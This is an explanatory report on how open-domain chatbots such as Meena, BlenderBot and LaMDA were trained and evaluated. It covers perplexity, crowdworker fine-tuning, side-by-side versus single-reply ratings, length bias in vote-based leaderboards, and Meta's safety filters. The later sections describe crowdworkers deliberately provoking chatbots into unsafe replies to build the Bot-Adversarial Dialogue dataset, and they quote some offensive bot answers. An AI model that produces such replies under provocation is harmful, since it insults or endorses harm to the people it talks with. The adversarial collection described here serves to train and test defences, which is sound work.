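Training reduces perplexity, and versions of Meena with lower perplexity scored higher on SSA. If this trend continued, a better-trained network might get from 72% to the human score of 86% without learning from ratings. Adiwardana and colleagues said they didn't know whether it would continue.

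Meena's results showed one limit to predicting SSA from perplexity. People scored 14 points higher on SSA than the basic version of Meena, and the full version closed half of that gap with the same network and therefore the same perplexity. Perplexity can predict SSA only if the method of generating replies stays fixed. The models used to establish the relationship were also similar to each other and had learned from the same data.

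BlenderBot followed this pattern less closely. On held-out Reddit conversations, the version with 9.4 billion parameters had a perplexity of 12.2, against 13.3 for the version with 2.7 billion. But when Roller and colleagues had evaluators compare the two directly, the evaluators chose the smaller model for a long conversation 56% of the time.

LaMDA's results weakened the argument further. Without fine-tuning, going from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters raised the share of sensible replies only from 76.6% to 80.2%, whereas the fine-tuned 137-billion-parameter model reached 92.3%. Thoppilan and colleagues thought that matching this by size alone might take a model several orders of magnitude larger. They varied size rather than perplexity, so they didn't test Google's line directly, but making models bigger was the obvious way to keep lowering perplexity, and it made replies more sensible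 only slowly.

### Conversations written for BlenderBot to copy

Roller and colleagues took a different approach to improving what the network had learned. Reddit threads are mostly group discussions, and BlenderBot needed to talk to one person at a time. They therefore fine-tuned it on four sets of conversations between pairs of crowdworkers:

| Dataset | Turns | What the crowdworkers did |
|---|---|---|
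| ConvAI2 | 140,000 | Got to know each other while playing characters described in a few sentences, such as "I have a pet hamster" |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 50,000 | One described an emotional situation and the other responded with sympathy |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 194,000 | Discussed one of about 1,250 topics in depth, drawing on Wikipedia |
| Blended Skill Talk | 76,000 | Combined all three skills in one conversation |

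The fourth set is meant to keep a model from choosing its reply based only on whether it has a character or a topic. Among the first three sets, only ConvAI2 came with characters and only Wizard of Wikipedia came with topics, so a model trained on both could learn to talk about itself whenever it had a character and recite facts whenever it had a topic, regardless of what the other person had just said.

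*Can You Put it All Together* (Smith, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook collected the blended conversations. Crowdworkers left to themselves might stick to one style, so one person in each pair got suggested replies from three models on each turn, one model for each of the other datasets. That person could use, edit or ignore a suggestion, and chose one 20.5% of the time.

In one conversation, a video game designer mentioned playing games to relax after a stressful day. The empathy model suggested "I enjoy doing that after a hard day at work as well", followed by a sentence expressing hope that it was relaxing. The crowdworker changed "doing that" to "a good gaming session" and dropped the second sentence.

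Crowdworkers judged replies suggested by a model other than BlenderBot when they accepted, edited or rejected them. But BlenderBot's training data kept only the messages they finally sent. It did not record which suggestions they had rejected, or that the edited wording was better than the original.

Smith and colleagues also discarded poor conversations, such as those where someone wrote fewer than three words per message, triggered a safety classifier or accepted every suggestion unchanged. Other crowdworkers then labelled more than 700 of the remaining conversations for knowledge, empathy, personal background and personal situations. Just over 70% of those labelled contained at least three of the four.

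BlenderBot learned from all four datasets by ordinary next-token prediction. Given a character, sometimes a topic, and the conversation so far, it learned to predict the crowdworker's next message, which served as a demonstration of a good reply. To test the result, Facebook had both the fine-tuned model and the one trained only on Reddit talk to themselves. Evaluators who read the conversations clearly preferred the fine-tuned model.

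A model that learns from demonstrations also learns the demonstrators' bad habits. BlenderBot often changed the subject before a conversation got deep, and Roller and colleagues suspect it learned this from the ConvAI2 dataset, where strangers move quickly from one topic to the next.

A model also can't learn from demonstrations what it does too often. BlenderBot asked about hobbies far more often than people do, even though each question was reasonable by itself. Facebook tried to correct this without ratings by counting the phrases the model produced during training, comparing the counts with those in human conversations, and lowering the probability of overused phrases. In 100 conversations, "Do you have" fell from 110 uses to 60, still ten times the human figure. Evaluators showed no significant preference for the corrected model, perhaps because the conversations they read were too short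 for the repetition to become annoying.

### A minimum reply length

BlenderBot generated its replies with beam search, which had worked badly for Meena. Facebook added two restrictions to avoid short, repetitive answers.

The first was a minimum length of 20 tokens, or roughly 13 words. Beam search ends a reply when it selects the end-of-message marker. The software made that marker unavailable until the reply had 20 tokens, so the model could not stop at "I don't know."

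Setting a minimum reply length raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's average from 9.5 tokens to 21.3. That average is close to the minimum, so most replies ended almost as soon as they were allowed to. People chatting with each other averaged 18 tokens.

Facebook chose the number by having evaluators compare conversations that the model held with itself. Each row below compares one minimum with no minimum at all:

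| Minimum length | Preferred the minimum | Preferred no minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 52% | 48% |
| 10 tokens | 68% | 32% |
| 20 tokens | 83% | 17% |
| 40 tokens | 82% | 18% |

The researchers also trained a classifier to predict how long a person's next message would be and set the minimum to match. This allowed short replies where they seemed natural and did about as well as the best fixed minimum (81% to 19%). But it made the system more complicated, so they kept the fixed minimum of 20 tokens. The drawback is that even a yes-or-no question gets a reply at least that long.

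The second restriction stopped the model from using any three-token sequence that had already appeared in the reply or the conversation. All ten of Meena's beam-search answers about the ocean contain "like the ocean", which is also in the question, so this restriction would have blocked them all. BlenderBot's evaluators preferred conversations with full blocking by 59% to 41%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

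With both restrictions in place, beam search did about as well as sample-and-rank, which won 52% of comparisons against it.

### How fine-tuning changed unsafe replies

Fine-tuning on these conversations roughly halved how often a toxicity classifier flagged the model's replies to Reddit contexts. Roller and colleagues measured this on the smallest BlenderBot, which has 90 million parameters, without filtering its replies. They also checked the replies against a list of unsafe words, but unlike the classifier, the list can't catch offensive remarks made of ordinary words.

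| Who replied | Reddit contexts: word list | Reddit contexts: classifier | ConvAI2 contexts: word list | ConvAI2 contexts: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.9% | 18.5% | 0.32% | 3.8% |
| Model trained only on Reddit | 4.4% | 17.8% | 0.10% | 12.1% |
| Model after fine-tuning | 0.6% | 9.5% | 0.05% | 1.6% |

On Reddit contexts, the model trained only on Reddit used far fewer words from the word list than real users did, but it triggered the classifier almost as often. Checking only for listed words would have made the model look much safer than it was.

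The change is more striking on ConvAI2 contexts, which are friendly conversations. Before fine-tuning, the model replied to them the way people write on Reddit, and the classifier flagged its replies about three times as often as human replies. After fine-tuning, the classifier flagged the model's replies less than half as often as human ones.

The effect also appeared in the larger, 2.7-billion-parameter version. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar check, in which fine-tuning reduced flagged replies from 19.3% to 10.0% on Reddit contexts and from 8.1% to 1.8% on ConvAI2 contexts.

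But when crowdworkers deliberately provoked chatbots into saying something offensive, the benefit disappeared. Xu and colleagues gave models the contexts from 180 such conversations, and people judged 55% of the fine-tuned model's replies acceptable, compared with 57.2% for the model trained only on Reddit. Polite conversations contain few insults or leading questions about race, so a model trained on them has little chance to learn how to answer either. Chatbots also tend to copy the language in a conversation, so a hostile user makes offensive replies more likely.

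## Single-reply ratings and side-by-side comparisons as measures of a chatbot

Google measured Meena by having people rate its replies one at a time. Facebook tested BlenderBot by having people read two whole conversations and choose between the speakers. BlenderBot beat Meena easily on Facebook's test, but the result depended heavily on how long BlenderBot's replies were.

### How ACUTE-Eval works

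Facebook's test was ACUTE-Eval, which Li, Weston and Roller (2019) had proposed the year before. Researchers first collect conversations between people and each chatbot. A crowdworker sees one conversation from each chatbot side by side, with the chatbots' messages in colour and the human partners' messages in grey. The crowdworker picks one of the two chatbots in answer to a question and usually gives a short reason. The researchers repeat this with other pairs of conversations and count the votes.

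For BlenderBot, Facebook measured engagingness by asking "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" and humanness by asking "Which speaker sounds more human?"

Li and her co-authors chose these wordings by testing 13 questions on about 20 crowdworkers each. Ten of the questions used one pair of conversations and three used another. In each pair, one conversation was between two people and the other between a person and a weak chatbot. When crowdworkers had to call one speaker interesting and the other boring, 87% made the same choice. When asked which was "more boring to talk to", only 70% agreed. Smaller gaps between wordings mean little, because each crowdworker's answer counts for about five percentage points. High agreement also doesn't prove that a question measures the right thing.

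The side-by-side method includes a check on the judges. Each crowdworker first compares a conversation between two people to one with a weak chatbot, and the researchers discard the votes of anyone who prefers the chatbot. Scores out of five are harder to check this way because a particular score is rarely obviously wrong.

### The case for comparisons

Some people rate more generously than others. If a generous rater scores chatbot A and a harsh one scores chatbot B, A will look better than it is. In a side-by-side comparison, the same person rates both, so the generosity cancels out. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, add that choosing is easier than scoring because the rater doesn't have to keep to a consistent standard.

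Comparisons also let researchers reuse old conversations. Google never released Meena, but it published some of Meena's chats, so Facebook could show them to its own judges. Reading a whole conversation can reveal faults that no single reply shows, such as repetition.

Li and colleagues found that ACUTE-Eval was often, but not always, better than scores at telling chatbots apart. On one dataset, it showed significant differences in 8 of 10 pairings, compared with 6 for scores. On another, it showed them in 3 of 9 pairings, compared with 5 for scores. It showed them in all 9 only when the chatbots talked to themselves.

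These "self-chats" are easy to collect because nobody has to talk to the chatbot, and Facebook used them to choose many of BlenderBot's settings. But their results can be misleading. A model from the company Hugging Face ranked fourth of seven chatbots when it talked to people and last when it talked to itself, because its conversations with itself quickly deteriorated.

Roller and colleagues also criticized Google's evaluation of Meena. Google had not released the fixed test contexts or the exact wording of its questions, so nobody else could repeat the test. Google's score, SSA, was a proxy for how human a chatbot sounded, whereas Facebook asked raters about that directly. The people who chatted with Meena also knew which system they were testing, and some greeted it by name.

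Roller and colleagues describe those people as Google employees. According to Google's paper, they were crowdworkers, and employees took part only in the conversations between people. Either way, Facebook's comparison had the same problem, because its judges read the same published chats.

### The case for single ratings

A 75 to 25 vote between two chatbots shows which one raters preferred, but not whether either was good or what the loser did wrong. Google's ratings of single replies could show that a chatbot made sense but was never specific, which gives its developers something to fix. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) proposes a more detailed version, in which annotators mark whether each turn shows particular behaviours.

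Single ratings also allow comparison with a fixed standard. Two years after Meena, Google could test LaMDA on the same 1,477 contexts and ask raters the same two questions. Adding another chatbot to such a test takes one more set of ratings, whereas comparing every chatbot with every other soon takes many. Li and colleagues compared seven chatbots and people with one another, which made 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairings.

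Single-reply ratings and side-by-side comparisons use different scales. The full version of Meena trailed people by only seven points on SSA, yet Facebook's judges preferred people to Meena by 72 to 28. These results can be consistent because small differences per reply add up over a conversation. Google's raters found that 97% of people's messages made sense. If mistakes occur independently, the chance that seven messages in a row all make sense is 81% at that rate (0.97⁷), but only 48% for a chatbot that makes sense 90% of the time (0.9⁷).

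### BlenderBot against Meena

For the main contest, Facebook collected 100 conversations between crowdworkers and each version of BlenderBot. Each had at least 14 turns and began with "Hi!", as Google's had. The judges then compared them with Meena's published chats:

| Version of BlenderBot | More engaging (BlenderBot–Meena) | More human (BlenderBot–Meena) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters | 75–25 | 65–35 |
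| The same, without a minimum reply length | 50–50 | 46–54 |
| 2.7 billion, trained only on Reddit | 53–47 | 56–44 |
| 90 million parameters | 61–39 | 59–41 |
| 9.4 billion parameters | 67–33 | 66–34 |

The standard 2.7-billion-parameter model won clearly on both questions. Its 20-token minimum made its replies about twice as long as Meena's, which averaged 10.4 tokens. When Facebook removed the minimum, the same network's replies were about as short as Meena's, and it only tied with Meena on engagingness, or which chatbot judges would rather talk to, and came out slightly behind on humanness.

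Length had already mattered in Facebook's self-chat tests, where a 20-token minimum beat no minimum by 83 to 17. But two results suggest that BlenderBot didn't win on length alone. A 40-token minimum did no better than a 20-token one, and the model trained only on Reddit, which seems to have had the same minimum as BlenderBot, barely beat Meena. BlenderBot apparently needed both training on crowdworkers' conversations and replies long enough to use what it had learned.

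Longer replies may also have improved conversations by giving the other person more to respond to. People wrote an average of 16.3 tokens per message to the standard BlenderBot, 11.3 to the version without a minimum reply length, and 8.2 to Meena. Roller and colleagues interpret longer messages as a sign of interest, since typing takes effort, though people may also match the length of the messages they receive.

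In *LEGOEval*, Li, Arnold and colleagues (2021) repeated Facebook's comparison of BlenderBot with Meena to demonstrate their software for running crowdsourced tests. With 114 judgements, BlenderBot won 72% to 28% on engagingness and 68% to 32% on humanness. The margin of error is about eight or nine points, so these results fit Facebook's well. Facebook is therefore unlikely to have won just because of which judges it happened to hire. But Meena was still unavailable, so the replication used Meena's old conversations, and it didn't test the effect of reply length.

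### The near-tie with people

Facebook also compared BlenderBot's conversations with those between Google employees. The judges preferred the people by only 51 to 49. Taken at face value, this would mean that a chatbot from 2020 was about as good to talk to as a person.

Roller and colleagues wrote that they were nowhere near as close to solving open-ended conversation as the result suggested. Their chats were short and mostly stayed on shallow subjects, so they rarely tested BlenderBot's knowledge. BlenderBot also repeated phrases across conversations, which a judge who reads one conversation at a time can't notice. The researchers tried chats of 28 turns and compared the second halves with the shorter chats, but found no significant difference.

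The result also depended on whose conversations were used as the "human level". BlenderBot beat conversations between crowdworkers 56 to 44, although the difference wasn't significant. The Google employees' conversations beat the crowdworkers' by the same margin, perhaps because some of the employees knew each other.

Doğruöz and Skantze (2022), in *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, argue that such tests cover only a small part of what people use conversation for. Two annotators classified 50 of Meena's published chats using a list of 39 kinds of everyday conversation, such as gossip, making plans and breaking bad news, which earlier researchers had compiled from students' diaries. Both labelled 44 of the chats small talk. Both also gave that label to 49 of 50 conversations between people, so the cause was probably not the chatbot but the instructions, which left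 strangers with nothing in particular to discuss.

In a pilot study, one tester held 16 kinds of conversation, first with BlenderBot and then with a person. When the tester proposed deciding together how to spend 1,000 dollars, BlenderBot agreed enthusiastically. Asked how they should split the money, it suggested going to the bank for a cashier's check, and soon afterwards it brought up its cat. Five judges compared each pair of conversations and rated whom they would rather talk to, on a scale from −3 (definitely the chatbot) to 3 (definitely the person). The median rating favoured the person in every kind of conversation except persuasion, where it was 0.

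BlenderBot's replies were longer than the person's, averaging 16.4 words against 11.6, but it still lost the comparison because it didn't keep track of the conversation.

But the study is too small to explain Facebook's near-tie. It had one tester, who knew when the other party was a chatbot, and only one pair of conversations of each kind. The judges also strongly preferred the human in small talk, where BlenderBot should have done well if the choice of subject were the only problem.

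### Five methods on the same chatbots

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), a later Facebook paper, compares five ways of having crowdworkers judge the same chatbots. The team included two of ACUTE-Eval's three inventors.

In the first method, a crowdworker chatted with two models at once, chose between their replies at every turn, and continued the conversation from the chosen reply. The second was ACUTE-Eval, and the third was ACUTE-Eval with self-chats. In the other two, a crowdworker talked to one model, marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting, and gave the model scores out of five at the end.

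The researchers compared the standard 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot with three others: the same model without a minimum reply length, the 90-million-parameter version, and the model trained only on Reddit. The table shows how often the standard model beat each of them on preference. For the single ratings, the researchers repeatedly drew ratings of both models at random and counted how often the standard one scored higher.

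| Standard model compared with | Choice at each turn | Choice between conversations | Choice between self-chats | Rating of each reply | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum length | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| 90 million parameters | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| Trained only on Reddit | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |

No method was best in every case. Choosing at each turn worked very well against the Reddit model, whose replies often made little sense. The researchers suspect that people notice nonsense more easily during a conversation than when reading it afterwards. For models that differed only in size, the single ratings showed slightly larger differences than the comparisons did.

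The two methods' results differed most when one model wrote longer replies than the other. Across all three questions (preference, humanness and interestingness), the model with longer replies won 73% to 85% of the time in comparisons but only 52% to 65% with single ratings. Smith and colleagues think a difference in length is much more noticeable when both models' replies are seen side by side.

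When people saw one model at a time, their raw ratings were nearly the same for how engaging the replies were: they marked 70% of the standard model's replies as engaging and 71% of those from the model with shorter replies. They found the standard model's replies interesting more often, by 44% to 35%, so they did notice some benefit from longer replies.

These results could mean that comparisons are better at detecting a real improvement, or that they exaggerate a superficial one, and the study can't show which. Smith and colleagues expected the standard BlenderBot to be better and treated a higher win rate for it as the sign of a better method. That is reasonable for the Reddit model but circular for reply length, especially as Facebook had already used comparisons to choose the 20-token minimum.

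The reasons crowdworkers gave suggest that at least some of them cared about length itself. Those who chose the longer replies often used words such as "detailed" and "longer", while those who chose the shorter ones wrote "simple", "short" and "direct".

The study also found problems with single ratings. Scores depended heavily on the day the researchers collected them, perhaps because different crowdworkers were online, so the team had to test all four models at the same time. This weakens the claim that ratings are a fixed standard. The final scores also correlated more strongly with people's ratings of later replies than with their ratings of earlier ones, possibly because they remembered the end of the conversation better.

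Single-reply ratings took less work than side-by-side comparisons. Comparing two models on one question took about six hours of crowdworkers' time, while rating one model on all three questions took about four and a half. For two models and three questions, the total is roughly 17 or 18 hours for comparisons and 9 for ratings. These figures are the hours the researchers used, not the minimum needed for a clear result.

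### Length and style in later votes

Side-by-side voting has since become a common way to rank chatbots. On the public website Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength β:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group that created the site, introduced "style control", which adds the difference in style between the two replies:

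P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ × style difference)

Here γ measures the association between votes and a feature such as length, and the βs are the chatbots' scores after the model accounts for that feature. Arena, as the site is now called, explains that the model in effect gives the difference in length its own score, as it does each chatbot. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the style-controlled ranking has been the site's default since May 2025.

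*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) estimated a coefficient of 0.238 for reply length, while the largest for any kind of formatting was 0.029. If two chatbots were otherwise equal, one with a length advantage of one standard deviation would win about 56% of comparisons. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

The gap can be much wider when the replies differ greatly in length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that a reply 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won only 20% of votes, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth when Scale AI controlled for length.

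Scale AI's users also tended to prefer replies that took longer to load. The company suggests that people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) supports the idea that presentation can affect how people judge content. Voters were about 23 percentage points less likely to call an answer complete when it was stored and appeared all at once, even when the text was the same.

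Most of this evidence can't separate bias from quality, because a longer answer may be more complete. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, examined 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. Length, bold text and varied vocabulary were associated with winning. Adjusting for these and other features of style moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the rankings. If the adjustment had mainly removed bias, the new rankings should have agreed better with independent tests of the models' abilities, but they didn't.

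Extra length also mattered much more on Compar:IA when the answers were short. Among answers below the median length, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning, compared with 6% among longer answers. BlenderBot showed a similar pattern, improving a lot with a 20-token minimum but no further with a 40-token minimum. The comparison is loose because Compar:IA answers were much longer, with a median of 691 tokens.

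*Judging the Judges*, a 2026 study of bias in AI judges, tested the effect of formatting alone, using 30 pairs of answers with identical content, one formatted and one in plain prose. Two people who compared the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, which could easily be chance in so small a sample. Four of the five AI judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time.

Side-by-side judges don't always favour length. In *SocialArena* (2026), which tests how well language models handle social situations, the longer reply won just 51% of comparisons. The replies were short, and the judges had detailed criteria and had to justify every choice. Asking for reasons probably wasn't enough by itself to prevent a preference for length, since Smith and colleagues had required them for choices at each turn and still found a strong preference for the longer-winded BlenderBot.

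## Filtering unsafe replies with a separate classifier at Meta

Fine-tuning on crowdworkers' conversations made BlenderBot more polite in ordinary chat but no safer when users tried to provoke it. Xu and colleagues tested several remedies. The most effective one put a separate classifier between the chatbot and the user, leaving BlenderBot's own network unchanged.

### Checking both speakers

BlenderBot generates a reply, and a separate classifier checks both the reply and the user's message. If the classifier flags either one, the software sends a prepared reply instead.

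The researchers tried two kinds of prepared reply. One was a stock sentence that began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say." The other changed the subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics, picked at random. When a user said old people were gross, BlenderBot without the classifier replied in agreement. The version with the classifier replied with an offer to talk about the singer Gary Numan. The prepared reply becomes part of the context, so BlenderBot can continue the conversation if the user takes up the new subject.

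A false alarm interrupts a harmless conversation with an odd question about Gary Numan. One classifier triggered a change of subject in 2.6% of replies during friendly chats. If interruptions occur independently, the chance of at least one interruption in ten replies is 1 − 0.974¹⁰, or about 23%. Another classifier had a rate of 8%, which raises that chance to 57%.

When the classifier misses an offensive reply, the user sees it, and it stays in the context, where the model can copy it later. Making the classifier stricter reduces misses but usually causes more false alarms. Reducing both requires a better classifier, which mostly means better training data.

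### The first training data

Xu and colleagues started with two Transformers, of 256 million and 622 million parameters. They trained both on Reddit text and then fine-tuned them to label messages as safe or unsafe, using three existing collections:

- about 150,000 Wikipedia comments, labelled for personal attacks
- a set with 8,000 offensive examples, collected for research on dialogue safety
- 16,000 messages that crowdworkers had written to fool an earlier classifier

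They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that really are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe messages that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test contains 160 unsafe messages, and a classifier flags 100 messages, 80 of them correctly. Its precision is 80%, its recall is 50%, and its F1 is about 62%. F1 suits this task better than accuracy because a classifier that never flags anything would be very accurate if unsafe messages were rare.

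The smaller classifier scored between 80 and 91 on held-out examples from the three collections, but only 61 on conversations in which people had provoked a chatbot. The larger classifier did no better, and adding Reddit messages labelled by a classifier barely helped.

One likely reason is that all three collections consist of single messages written by people, whereas a chatbot's reply can be harmless by itself but offensive in context. In one test conversation, a user said they went to the park to take people's belongings when the owners weren't looking. BlenderBot answered, "That sounds like a lot of fun."

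### Bot-Adversarial Dialogue

To get more relevant examples, Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers each hold a 14-turn conversation with a chatbot, speaking naturally but trying to provoke an unsafe reply. (Google later collected LaMDA's safety labels in a similar way.) After each reply, the crowdworker marked it as safe or unsafe and, if it was unsafe, estimated how many people would object to it: almost nobody, under 10%, under half, or more than half. Three other people then checked the labels.

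The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, has 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 utterances by people and bots. About 40% of the utterances are offensive, and bots produced a third of those, or roughly 10,000. The bots replied offensively to about a third of people's offensive messages and 12.9% of their safe ones.

Many crowdworkers began by swearing at the bot, which existing classifiers could already detect, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive subjects. After that, the bots' replies became more offensive even though the crowdworkers' own messages became less so. People also improved with practice, and those who were good at the task from the start tended to return. These changes made the data more useful for training, but they mean the dataset can't be used to estimate how often a typical user would get an offensive reply.

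Training the larger classifier on these conversations as well as the older collections raised its F1 on held-out provoked conversations from about 61 to 80.8. A version that saw only the latest message scored 78.3, so most of the gain came from seeing examples of provocation rather than from reading the earlier turns.

The classifier also interrupted friendly conversations less often, changing the subject in 0.3% of replies, compared with 2.6% for the smaller classifier trained only on the older data.

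### Making the chatbot itself safer

A separate filter needs extra computing power, and it complicates sharing an open-source chatbot because whoever runs the model can leave the filter out. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried to change what the chatbot itself wrote.

The researchers used a classifier to remove offensive material from the Reddit data before training. One method removed any example in which the reply or its context was flagged, and kept 70% of the data. The other removed everything by any user with more than 12% of their posts flagged, and kept only 30%. When a 400-million-parameter model trained on the uncleaned data replied to Reddit contexts, an automatic classifier flagged 15.9% of its replies. Removing users reduced this to 11.1%, while removing examples reduced it to 5.8% despite discarding less data. Many people who are usually polite are occasionally offensive,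 and removing users left those people's offensive posts in the data.

Cleaned data, like the polite conversations used for fine-tuning, contains no examples of people responding to abuse, so a model trained on it may copy a user's insult or agree with it.

A control token is a label added to the context during training. A classifier labels each training reply as, for example, calm, cheerful or hostile, and the model learns what replies with each label are like. When the chatbot is running, the software always supplies the label the developers want. When a small model replied to Reddit contexts, the automatic classifier flagged 3.8% of its replies with the "calm" label, 16.1% with no label and 81.4% with the "hostile" label. But when people judged replies to provocation, "calm" was no better than no label.

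**Baked-in safety** uses the classifier to prepare the training data, and the finished chatbot runs without it. If the classifier flags a reply or the message before it, the researchers keep the message and replace the reply with a prepared one. In one example, somebody writes that they hate everyone, and the original reply is "I accept that I hate you too." The replacement suggests talking about Party City, a chain of shops. The model is then trained on the rewritten examples by ordinary next-token prediction. Unlike cleaned data, these examples still include plenty of abusive messages, always followed by a change of subject.

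The model becomes more cautious as the proportion of rewritten examples increases. From the lowest proportion tested to the highest, the share of Reddit contexts on which BlenderBot changed the subject rose from 0.2% to 66.1%, while the share of its replies that the automatic classifier flagged fell from 7.5% to 0.9%. Much of that improvement came from changing the subject. On friendly contexts, even the most cautious version did so only 0.2% of the time.

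The researchers also tried banning words on a list. This barely reduced the share of flagged replies.

### How the methods compared

The table shows three results for each method, where the paper reports them. The first is the share of its replies to Reddit contexts that an automatic classifier flagged. The second is the share of its replies that people found acceptable in 180 provoked conversations. The third is the vote on engagingness when its friendly chats were compared side by side with plain BlenderBot's.

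| Method | Flagged on Reddit contexts | Acceptable after provocation | Preferred to plain BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BlenderBot (2.7 billion parameters) | 10.0% | 55.0% | – |
| Filter trained on the older data | – | 87.2% | 45–55 |
| Filter also trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | – | 94.4% | 47–53 |
| The same, plus a filter for sensitive topics | – | 96.6% | 51–49 |
| Baked-in changes of subject | 0.9% | 75.6% | 46–54 |
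| Cleaned data (400 million parameters) | 5.8%, down from 15.9% | Not reported | Not reported |
| "Calm" control token (400 million parameters) | 3.8%, down from 16.1% | 60.0%, against 62.2% without | Not reported |

The first column has no figures for the filters because using one classifier to grade another mainly measures how similar they are. The small models had also been trained only on Reddit when those scores were taken, so their scores aren't directly comparable with BlenderBot's.

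None of the preference differences in the table is statistically significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that a chatbot can be made safer while staying about as engaging. However, the choice of prepared reply affected preference. A baked-in model that used the stock apology lost to plain BlenderBot by 60 to 40, a significant difference.

A different classifier filtered sensitive topics, detecting politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sex. Used alone, it changed the subject in 8% of friendly replies, and judges preferred plain BlenderBot by 63 to 37. It added little to the best safety filter, since the difference between 94.4% and 96.6% is only four replies out of 180.

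Baking in the older classifier raised acceptable replies to 75.6%, but using it as a filter raised them to 87.2%. This is probably because a filter checks the finished reply, while a baked-in model has to detect danger from the context and start changing the subject before it has written anything.

The score of 94.4% is probably somewhat too high, because the test conversations came from the same collection effort as the classifier's new training data. The filter also had clear failures. When someone asked BlenderBot whether it would kill a person if nobody could see, it replied that this was a tough question and it didn't know if it could, and the classifier let the reply through. The labels came only from people in the United States, as LaMDA's did.

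### From BlenderBot 2 to BlenderBot 3

BlenderBot 2 used a variant of baked-in safety in which the model classified its own replies. According to *BlenderBot 2.0*, a page on Facebook's dialogue research platform ParlAI, the model learned to add a warning marker to the end of any unsafe reply it wrote. Software running the chatbot could then look for the marker and replace the reply.

Facebook tested it on four kinds of context and counted the replies flagged by at least one of several automatic tools. On adversarial contexts, the share of flagged replies fell from 23.3% for the first BlenderBot to 5.0%. On unsafe contexts without deliberate provocation, it fell from 28.3% to 2.2%. The ParlAI team still recommended adding a safety layer.

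Facebook AI announced that its safety methods had reduced offensive replies by 90% and increased safe replies by 74.5%. These figures closely match the experiments on the first BlenderBot, where baked-in safety reduced flagged replies from 10.0% to 0.9% and the best filters raised acceptable replies from 55% to about 96%. They probably come from that earlier research rather than from a test of BlenderBot 2.

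In *There is no rose without a thorn*, outside researchers Lee, Shim and colleagues (2022) report finding few unsafe replies when they chatted with BlenderBot 2. One reply demeaned people of certain nationalities. The chatbot hadn't searched the internet before writing it, so the researchers suspected its training data, and they found hate speech in one of the crowdsourced datasets that Facebook had used.

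For BlenderBot 3, Meta returned to a separate classifier. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, explain that their earlier tests had found this safer without making the chatbot less engaging. The new system combined several measures:

- a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments, messages written to fool classifiers, and Bot-Adversarial Dialogue
- a list of unsafe keywords
- separate checks for subjects such as self-harm and covid, with prepared messages for each
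- training on conversations in which a speaker responds gracefully after being told that they said something offensive

The classifier and keyword list checked both speakers, as in the 2020 design, and triggered a change of subject.

Before any filtering, automatic tools flagged 27.8% of the largest model's replies as unsafe in the hardest test, where the contexts were both unsafe and adversarial, compared with 16.1% for the first BlenderBot. The new model did better than the old one in the three easier tests, so its greater size and newer training had helped there, but not in the hardest test.

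Meta also told users when the filter had made the chatbot abruptly change the subject. A system message, separate from the chatbot's own messages, explained that a safety check had stopped the conversation on the previous subject. For *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) had 40 people try the interface and interviewed them about it. Participants found it useful to have a separate voice explaining what the chatbot was doing.

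### BlenderBot 3 in public

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. Within three days, *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that the chatbot had repeated antisemitic stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. The chatbot also criticised Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, telling the BBC, "His company exploits people for money and he doesn't care" (Geo News, 2022).

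Only the antisemitic remarks were clearly what the filter was meant to stop. A classifier trained on insults and hate speech isn't trained to detect false claims about who won an election. Criticism of a company's chief executive may embarrass the company, but it isn't necessarily unsafe. The Conversation found the Zuckerberg answers unsurprising from a network trained on hundreds of billions of words from the internet. In ABC 17 News' *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus advised people not to take such systems seriously, because they don't understand the world they are talking about.

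On 8 August, Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, called the offensive replies "painful to see" but defended the demonstration as necessary for building better systems. Meta AI had by then collected 70,000 conversations. Users had flagged as inappropriate 0.11% of the 260,000 messages covered by their feedback, or nearly 300. All participants had agreed not to provoke the chatbot deliberately.

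Fortune (2022) contrasted this with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft quickly withdrew in 2016 after the bot denied the Holocaust. Meta kept BlenderBot 3 online and was still collecting conversations after mid-November.

Outside the laboratory, the filter still let some inappropriate replies through. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers judge a sample of the chatbot's replies from those conversations, and they found 1.1% inappropriate. Users had flagged only 0.11%, but most never clicked a feedback button, so that figure was almost certainly too low.

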